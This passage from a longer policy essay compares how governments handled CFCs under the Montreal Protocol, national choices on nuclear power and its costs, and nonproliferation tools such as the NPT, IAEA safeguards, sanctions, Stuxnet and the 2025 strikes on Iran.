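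Governments allowed exemptions for essential uses. They agreed in 1992 that a use was essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depended on it and there was no feasible alternative. UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* collects this and the other decisions up to 2002. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used a tiny share of the world's CFCs. When the United States ended it for the most common inhaler at the end of 2008, patented products replaced cheap generic ones, and the average insured patient's payment rose from about $14 to about $25. Banning CFC inhalers earlier would have imposed the same kind of cost sooner, with almost no benefit to the ozone layer.

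In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, another CEI paper, Lieberman objects that the costs were substantial and the threat was far less serious than people had claimed. The costs were substantial. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put them at $235 billion worldwide between 1987 and 2060. It put the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, not counting some 333,500 avoided deaths from skin cancer. At the American value of a statistical life, avoiding those deaths is worth $4.7 trillion, and even a tenth of that would be twice the cost. Lieberman judges the threat by how little damage people had seen by the time of writing, when the controls were already working. NASA scientists later simulated a world in which CFC use kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

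### Bringing in the rest of the world

In the 1980s, developing countries used few CFCs, but they were about to buy hundreds of millions of refrigerators. China and India wouldn't join a treaty that made those refrigerators more expensive to solve a problem richer countries had caused. The original 1987 treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person, but it didn't cover the added expense.

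In London, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra cost of switching. If a factory can make refrigerators with CFCs for $10 million or without them for $12 million, the fund can pay the $2 million difference. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent billions of dollars, which is small compared with the benefits the EPA had estimated for the United States alone.

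The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and later could not sell to them either. Members also had to stop importing from non-members the products containing CFCs that were listed in an annex, such as car air conditioners and refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose more suppliers and customers each time another country joined. The restrictions also made it pointless for a manufacturer to move to a country without limits and export from there. Every country eventually joined.

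The fund is now short of money. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reports that the treaty's technical panel estimated the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new. The previous three-year total was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

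### Recovery and cheating

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

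The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because the winds around Antarctica were unusually strong. NASA scientist Paul Newman said in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. American government scientists now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

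The ozone layer's recovery is delayed partly because the treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% escapes. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and the leaks could delay recovery by about seven years.

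Some companies have also broken the ban. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers were using illegal CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. Some of the gas is still trapped in foam. In South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka says nobody knows how much, and a large stock would delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few more years.

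Nobody has found the source of the rest of the increase, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring station nearby. Governments discussed new stations in November 2026 but couldn't agree on how to run them or on measures against illegal trade. Air measurements of HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases under the treaty, still don't match what countries report.

### Whether other technologies could follow

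Several features of CFCs made them easy to prohibit, and other technologies for which people cite the Montreal Protocol as a model may not share them. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Regulators could compare the amount leaving the factories with the amount in the air. The main producers also expected to sell the substitutes, so a ban threatened them less than it otherwise would have.

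Substitutes were less developed in 1987 than they now appear. Nobody was selling a good replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and expanded it again in 1986, when the threat returned. A firm limit with a deadline can therefore help create substitutes, and it would be a mistake to wait until they are all on the market before setting one. But chemists already had good candidates in 1987, and a deadline can't guarantee that such candidates exist.

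CFCs could be replaced because people used them to keep food cold, and another gas could do that too. In the disputed virus experiments, by contrast, the researchers want to study the dangerous trait itself. Some safer experiments may answer part of the same question, but none can fully replace the risky ones.

Ozone loss is also slow, and the layer recovers once emissions stop. Governments could start with a modest cut and tighten it as evidence came in, which made Collingridge's dilemma much less severe. Detecting violations late was also less dangerous. Illegal CFC-11 emissions went on for years and probably delayed recovery by only a year or so, whereas a pandemic virus that escaped from one laboratory could kill millions of people before anyone worked out where it came from.

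## Nuclear power: how Germany, Japan, France and South Korea chose differently

A nuclear reactor makes electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms. It gives off almost no soot or carbon dioxide. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, so if the cooling fails, it can melt and release radioactive material over a wide area. That happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami cut off the power to the cooling pumps. In 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded while it was running.

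Every country eventually accepted the same treaty on CFCs, but countries have not reached a similar agreement on nuclear reactors. Germany prohibited them, Japan stopped all of its reactors and has restarted some, France kept nearly all of its reactors, and South Korea began a phase-out and then abandoned it. Countries that close reactors also have to replace the electricity, and they have often used coal, which kills people even when plants operate normally.

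### Germany's phase-out

Germans protested against nuclear plants in the 1970s, well before fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens agreed with the utilities on a gradual phase-out. Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives in 2010, a few months before the Fukushima accident. Within days of the accident, Merkel took eight older reactors offline. About 250,000 people then demonstrated against nuclear power, and in summer 2011 parliament voted to close all seventeen reactors by 2022.

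Reactors supplied about a quarter of German electricity at the time. Germany could replace them more easily than most countries could because it had plenty of coal, neighbours to trade electricity with and a growing wind and solar industry. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of residents supported the phase-out. By the time the last three reactors closed in April 2023, after Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found 59% against closing them.

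Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets the exit but calls it irreversible. ERR's *Merz* explains that a reversal needs a majority in parliament. His coalition partner, the SPD, refuses to support one, and Merz has ruled out working with the far-right AfD. The cost of a reversal is also disputed. Jens Spahn, who leads Merz's party in parliament, put it at €9 billion to €10 billion, according to Infostart's *Kapott egy újabb lökést az atomerőművek „újraélesztésének” ügye Németországban* (2026). A bank's study cited in Berliner Zeitung's *Habecks Ex-Staatssekretär räumt ein* gives €21 billion to €42 billion for six reactors.

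### Japan's shutdown and slow restart

Japan has almost no fuel of its own and kept building reactors after Chernobyl. About 160,000 people fled the Fukushima accident. Japan's other reactors have to stop regularly for inspection, and after the accident the authorities would not let them restart, although no law closed them. By May 2012 none was running. Utilities burned imported gas, coal and oil instead, at an extra cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of GDP.

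The shutdown proved temporary. A new regulator issued stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and power failures in 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in 2015. In practice, a restart also needs the consent of the prefecture's governor. Most Japanese people opposed restarts for years, but a 2023 poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found a narrow majority in favour.

Japan has now restarted 15 reactors, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). In 2025 the government dropped its aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible, partly because it expected AI data centres to need more electricity. In July 2026 it announced plans to replace two to five old reactors by the 2040s. But a change of policy can't remove every obstacle. In September 2026 Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka because it had falsified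 data on earthquake resistance. At three other plants, the spent fuel pools will be full within about five years, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026).

### France and South Korea

France also lacked fuel. After the oil shock of 1973, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge reactor programme without a vote in parliament, and the state utility EDF built 58 reactors of a few standard types. The programme continued after Chernobyl, but Fukushima changed public opinion. In June 2011 the pollster Ifop found that 77% of French people wanted to give up nuclear power, most of them over 25 to 30 years. François Hollande became president the next year on a promise to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from 75% to 50% by 2025.

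Parliament wrote the 50% target into law in 2015, but replacing that much electricity in ten years was never realistic. The government postponed the target to 2035, and parliament repealed it in 2023. France has closed only two reactors since Fukushima, both at Fessenheim on the German border. It now operates 57 reactors and plans at least six more.

South Korea imports nearly all its fuel and can't buy electricity from its neighbours. It kept building reactors after Chernobyl under a military government and after Fukushima under an elected one. Public trust in nuclear power fell in 2012 and 2013, when investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and again in 2016 after an earthquake near several reactors. President Moon Jae-in, elected in 2017, cancelled planned reactors and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two that were partly built.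 After weeks of study, 59.5% wanted to finish them, but 53% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Moon's successor dropped Moon's nuclear phase-out in 2022. The present government, elected in 2025, has kept plans for two more large reactors.

### What closing reactors cost Germany

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if Germany had kept the ten reactors it closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a computer model on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and output, then used it to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced in each hour with and without the closures. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of the closures with those of growing wind and solar power and changing fuel prices.

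The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The economists estimated how much pollution the extra fuel produced, and that this pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million, using a figure for Germany.

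| Effect of the closures | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| More expensive generation and imports | $1.6bn |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | $1.8bn |
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7bn |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2bn |
| Lower costs of accidents and waste | −$0.2bn |
| Total (with rounding) | $12.2bn |

The deaths make up most of the total cost and are hard to measure. When the economists used readings from air monitors near the power plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), gives a total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. At the high end, *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year, over a period in which Germany also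 closed its remaining reactors.

Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at Berkeley, objected that everyone already knew coal was worse than nuclear power. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, he said the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run, as it gives up fossil fuels altogether. Jarvis replied that the German debate had been about prices and carbon, and had hardly considered air pollution. Both are right. The study is a good guide to whether a country should close existing reactors, but it isn't much help in deciding whether to build new ones, which cost far more.

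The comparison also depends on what would have happened to renewables. Wind and solar grew by more than the lost nuclear output, but if the reactors had kept running, that growth could have replaced coal instead. Supporters of the phase-out answer that renewables would have grown more slowly without it. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by crediting the phase-out with an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by the end of the period, which lowered the yearly cost only to $10.4 billion. They based that figure on Germany's 2011 decision to raise its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity. The share reached about 45% in 2020, so anyone who credits the phase-out with much of that growth will think 30 terawatt-hours is too low.

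### How likely a disaster would have to be

Closing Germany's reactors earlier also reduced the risk of a disaster. At $12 billion a year for 21 years, the phase-out costs about $250 billion. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is about $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even if keeping the reactors open carried a one-in-three chance of such an accident over those years.

The actual chance was probably much lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were as risky as the average, its chance of such an accident over 21 years was roughly 0.4% to 1%. Even if the phase-out costs only €3 billion a year, the lowest published figure, the break-even chance is about 9%. At that cost and a 1% chance, closure would be worthwhile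 only if the accident cost about nine times the highest estimate for Fukushima.

Supporters of closure can reply that Fukushima was not the worst case, because the wind blew most of the radioactive material out to sea. In March 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked for a worst-case scenario, in which people might have to leave areas up to 250 kilometres from the plant, including Tokyo. An accident that emptied a capital city could well cost nine times as much, but it would be less likely than another Fukushima.

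Merkel's Ethics Commission, which included scientists, church leaders and business people, considered this problem in 2011. Some members thought nobody should weigh a nuclear disaster against ordinary harms, because its damage has no clear limit in space or time. Others compared the risks and concluded that renewables and efficiency were safer. Both groups recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. The first argument resembles Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle, which applies only when people care little about what they give up. Germany's phase-out did not meet that condition, because coal, rather than wind, largely replaced the reactors for the first several years, and Germany could have closed its coal plants first.

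Supporters also point to nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Germany still has no permanent site for it. Closing reactors stops them from producing more, but the country must still bury the waste from decades of operation. Another worry is proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons, because plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The phase-out did little to reduce that risk in Germany, where the enrichment plant at Gronau is still running.

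Distrust of operators is a better argument, because estimates of accident risk usually assume that companies follow the rules. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant, admitted in 2002 to falsifying inspection records. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the 2011 accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the company, the regulator and the government. The forged certificates in South Korea and the false data at Hamaoka suggest that such misconduct was not limited to Japan in 2011.

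Patrick Graichen, a senior energy official when Germany closed its last reactors, still defends the decision to close them. In November 2026 he conceded that the reactors would have supplied more electricity fairly cheaply, but he considered the accident risk more important. An economic institute cited by Berliner Zeitung estimated that keeping the three reactors open would have lowered wholesale electricity prices by 1% to 8% between April and December 2023. The institute did not subtract the cost of running them.

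Many Germans seem to have made a similar judgement without calculating it. TSE's *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) notes that people accept dispersed risks more easily than concentrated ones. Road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, for example, but plane and train crashes upset people more. Deaths from coal smoke are also dispersed, and doctors cannot tell which patients would have lived if a particular reactor had stayed open.

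### Deaths from cold in Japan

Japan's nuclear shutdown killed people partly by making electricity more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) follows 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Regions had relied on nuclear power for between 0% and 44% of their electricity, so prices rose by about 14% in Okinawa but 38% around Tokyo. Because the government had to approve every increase, the timing of the increases had little to do with demand for electricity.

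The economists used these jumps to separate the effect of price from the effects of the weather, the season and the energy-saving campaigns that followed the accident. When prices rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity, and the response was stronger in winter, when most Japanese homes rely on electricity for heating. One extra hour below freezing raised a city's death rate for the month by about 0.03%, and a 10% higher price added another 0.01 percentage points. There was no similar effect in hot weather. Higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014.

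Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident, but this depends on which figures one compares. They cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015 and a projection of 130 from radiation. The total is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths they attribute to higher prices in the cities they studied. (Parson's figure of roughly fifty evacuation deaths is much lower.) By their figures, the price effect is clearly larger only if one extends it to the whole country, which gives more than 4,500 deaths. That estimate is less certain, because the cities have just 28% of Japan's population and smaller towns may heat their homes differently.

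High world oil prices also raised electricity bills in these years, so the shutdown may not explain the whole increase. On the other hand, the study leaves out deaths from the smoke produced by burning extra fossil fuel. The government could probably have prevented many of the deaths from cold by helping people pay for heating, which would have been much cheaper than restarting reactors it did not yet trust.

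### Stricter rules and the price of reactors

Governments can also keep reactors and make them safer. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima was, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could rise far above Fukushima's defences, but did not act in time. A higher wall or waterproof generators might have prevented the disaster at a tiny fraction of its cost. After the accident, EDF estimated that extra safety work on its 58 reactors would cost around €10 billion, or about €170 million each.

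Safety rules can be much more expensive for reactors that are still under construction. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued that American regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. He said that new rules in the 1970s meant a plant needed 41% more steel, 27% more concrete and 50% more piping. Those increases are far too small to quadruple the cost by themselves, so most of the rise would have to come from labour and delay, as crews tore out finished work to meet rules that had changed since they started.

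Later research attributes less of the rise in costs to regulation. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, most of them at MIT, found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for more than half of the increase in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management, because a rule that changes halfway through construction also creates work for engineers and supervisors.

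Comparing countries helps because France and South Korea also tightened their rules after the accidents. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the overnight cost (construction cost without interest) of 349 reactors in seven countries. Many American reactors begun in the 1960s cost around $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity or less. Most American reactors still unfinished in 1979, when a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cost $3,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell by about half between the first imported reactors and the later domestic ones.

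France and South Korea each had one state-controlled utility, which ordered the same design many times and often built several copies on one site. American utilities ordered many designs from different builders, and opponents had more chances to challenge plants in hearings and in court. In a 2015 study of French and American reactors, Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found that experience lowered costs only when the same firm built the same model again. Frequent rule changes therefore cost more than strict rules that stay the same, because each change turns a familiar design into a new one.

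Critics, including the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, replied that leaving out interest hides the cost of delays, and that nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures. The forged certificates also call for caution, because some of the savings may have come from weak supervision. France lost its advantage once it stopped building regularly. Its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, used a new design. It joined the grid in 2024, twelve years late, and cost about four times the original estimate.

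### *Containing the Atom*

In *Containing the Atom* (2009), Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim tried to explain such differences by comparing how the United States and South Korea had talked about and governed nuclear power since the 1940s. Their main idea is the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of the good society that a country hopes to reach through technology. This picture influences what officials build and what people count as a failure.

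Americans already associated atomic energy with the bomb when their government began to promote reactors. The government presented itself as a responsible regulator that could control a dangerous technology. Three Mile Island released little radiation and caused no known deaths, but it cast doubt on that promise, and the government responded with more regulation. South Korean leaders presented nuclear power as a way out of poverty and dependence on other countries. With that view, an accident abroad was a reason to train better engineers, and abandoning nuclear power would have meant giving up on national development.

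The American and South Korean views of nuclear power also led to different kinds of protest. American opponents argued mainly about whether reactors were safe. South Korean opposition grew out of the democracy movement of the late 1980s, and opponents objected partly to the state's habit of imposing projects on local people. When the government chose the county of Buan for a waste site in 2003, residents fought the plan until officials dropped it. Two years later the government offered money and let towns compete for the site by referendum, and nearly 90% of voters in Gyeongju approved hosting it.

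Jasanoff and Kim make a good case that the United States and South Korea understood the same accidents differently, but comparing two countries can't show how much that difference mattered, because South Korea also had less fuel of its own and, until 1987, a government that could silence opponents. Japan also had little fuel and had built reactors in the name of national development, yet it stopped all of them after an accident on its own soil.

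## Nuclear weapons: from inspections to air strikes

Enriching uranium, whether for a reactor or a bomb, means raising the share of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that can sustain a chain reaction. Most plants do this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To make reactor fuel, which is up to 5% uranium-235, the centrifuges must remove about 860 of the other 993 atoms. To reach 60%, they must remove about 988, and to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons, only about 4 more. A country that can make reactor fuel can therefore already do most of the enrichment needed for bomb material.

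Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, so most measures against the spread of nuclear weapons target it. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today.

### The plan for international ownership

In early 1946 only the United States had the bomb. Its government asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished that March, rejects relying on a pledge not to use atomic weapons and concludes that even a pledge backed by inspections "holds no promise of adequate security". The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still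 operate safe reactors and laboratories under licence.

International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. An ordinary inspector who finds an enrichment plant has to work out what its owner intends to do with it. If only the authority may enrich uranium, any national plant is a violation, whatever its owner intends.

Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, warns that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, so punishment would have to be fast. Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to give them up earlier without a guarantee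 that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls later. Moscow had reasons to distrust Baruch's plan. Most UN members were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, so the veto was Moscow's main protection. The Americans would also have kept their nuclear monopoly while foreigners took over Soviet uranium mines. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov called the plan a device for preserving that monopoly.

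A gentler plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* records Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. American officials made no real concessions either. The UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

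### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, requires much less. It lets countries keep their own reactors and enrichment plants. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and receive help doing so. A member can leave with three months' notice.

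The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that countries keep the promise. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits, and should check highly enriched uranium every month. Inspectors have no power to stop a country from diverting material, so they aim to detect it early enough for other governments to respond.

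Safeguards are cheap. In the early 2020s the agency spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget, plus voluntary contributions, on safeguards for some 1,300 facilities worldwide. Safeguards also intrude less than international ownership would, but they work best on what a country has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

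### Export controls and alliances

India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to sell sensitive equipment without safeguards. Members lose sales, and buyers lose access to some civilian technology. These controls make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, but their coverage is incomplete. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using suppliers in countries with weak controls.

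An alliance reduces a country's desire for a bomb. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Congress's auditors counted $20.9 billion of American military spending in Japan and $13.4 billion in South Korea between 2016 and 2019, though those forces also serve other purposes. The more serious drawback is the risk that the United States will have to fight a nuclear war over another country's territory.

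Some sceptics think American promises of protection achieved more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes a similar treaty for AI, points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty, while most American allies held back because they expected American protection. A large majority of South Koreans now favour getting their own nuclear weapons, partly because they trust that protection less.

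Three of those four countries (India, Pakistan and Israel) never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had its first bomb before the treaty was open for signature. Only North Korea joined, cheated and left. That record overstates the treaty's effect, because countries that don't want a bomb are the most likely to sign. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Neutral Sweden gave up its weapons research without an American guarantee. In South Korea, the treaty and the alliance worked together. Washington threatened in the 1970s to withdraw its support, and Seoul ratified the NPT and cancelled a plant that could have produced plutonium. The sceptics are probably right that the treaty would have restrained far fewer countries without American power behind it, but American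 officials would also have found cheating harder to prove without inspectors.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran belongs to the NPT and says its programme is peaceful, but American intelligence agencies believe that it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran at first kept both its main enrichment plants secret. An opposition group exposed the first, Natanz, in 2002. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the second, Fordow, which is inside a mountain. Western leaders revealed it publicly four days later.

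In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its centrifuges and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. Negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. American officials had put it at two or three months. According to *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, the limits raised it to at least a year and would have kept it there for ten years. This estimate covered only the plants that Iran had declared.

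The IAEA expected the extra monitoring to cost €9.2 million a year. In exchange, the other powers lifted sanctions, which gave Iran access to roughly $50 billion of its own money. Opponents objected that Iran could spend the money on missiles and foreign militias, which the agreement didn't limit, and that the restrictions would start to expire in January 2026.

President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. By 2022 its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was as short as one week. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and would have noticed a rush to make a bomb. But a week would have left other governments very little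 time to agree on a response.

### Sanctions

Sanctions penalise a country for its nuclear programme by cutting off trade and money. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 between the first UN sanctions in 2006 and the start of serious negotiations in 2013. The US Treasury estimated in 2015 that sanctions had left Iran's economy 15% to 20% smaller than it would otherwise have been. That loss gave Iran a strong reason to accept limits, as long as accepting them would end the sanctions. After 2018 the sanctions returned, but Iran had just seen the United States abandon an agreement that Iran was keeping, and it expanded its programme.

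Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that European governments brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, after Iran failed to resume full cooperation with the inspectors, enter direct talks with Washington and account for its uranium.

Much of the harm from sanctions falls on ordinary Iranians. The Straits Times' *Why Trump's war has not broken Iran's economy* blames the American sanctions for a large loss of export income, which weakened the currency and made eggs, rice and meat increasingly unaffordable. Price controls and mismanagement made this worse. Mass protests followed a currency crash in December 2025, and the state killed thousands of people while suppressing them. Annual inflation reached 84% in August 2026, though by then war and a naval blockade were also pushing up prices. It is impossible to say how much of this suffering is due to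 sanctions alone, but sanctions are designed to work by making a country poorer, which causes great social harm.

### Sabotage

Sabotage is supposed to delay a programme without starting a war. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines around 2009 and 2010. Reporters traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. Officials in the Obama administration thought Stuxnet had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts doubted this, because Iran replaced the broken machines and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising.

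Most analysts also hold Israel responsible for killing several Iranian nuclear scientists. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the old weapons programme. Iran's parliament then ordered enrichment to 20% and less access for inspectors. The following April, an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran began enriching to 60% within a week. Sabotage was not the only cause, since Iran was already expanding its programme in response to sanctions, but both attacks gave Iran's leaders an occasion to take steps that shortened the time they would need to build a bomb.

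### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. American aircraft used their largest conventional bomb for the first time, against Fordow, and missiles hit Natanz and the research centre at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying during the attacks that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The 12-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

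Official accounts of the damage differ. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* cites one American strategy document that calls the programme "significantly degraded" and another that calls it "obliterated". Intelligence estimates of the time Iran would need to finish a bomb, which also requires shaping the uranium into a core and building a device to detonate it, are more useful. Officials described these estimates to Reuters in May 2026, and Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports them. The table compares them with the estimates of breakout time. A dash means there is no comparable public figure.

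| When | Time to enrich uranium for one weapon | Time to a finished weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 agreement | 2–3 months | – |
| Under the agreement | At least 1 year | About 1 year |
| 2022 | As little as 1 week | About 1 year |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Less than 1 week | 3–6 months |
| After the strikes | – | 9–12 months |
| May 2026, after two months of a second war | – | 9–12 months |

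The agreement added nine or ten months to breakout time, and the strikes added about six months to the time to a finished weapon. The two gains are not directly comparable. Both are changes in how long Iran would need if it decided to build a bomb, and neither measures how much its first bomb has actually been delayed. A measure that keeps the time needed at a year can be effective for as long as it lasts.

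*Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from FDD, a think tank that opposed the agreement, argues that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy did, because Iran stopped enriching uranium for the first time since 2006. That is a real achievement, and American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that enrichment had not resumed. But most of the danger the strikes reduced had appeared after the United States left the agreement, and the strikes failed to remove the uranium Iran had already enriched to 60%.

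### The war of 2026

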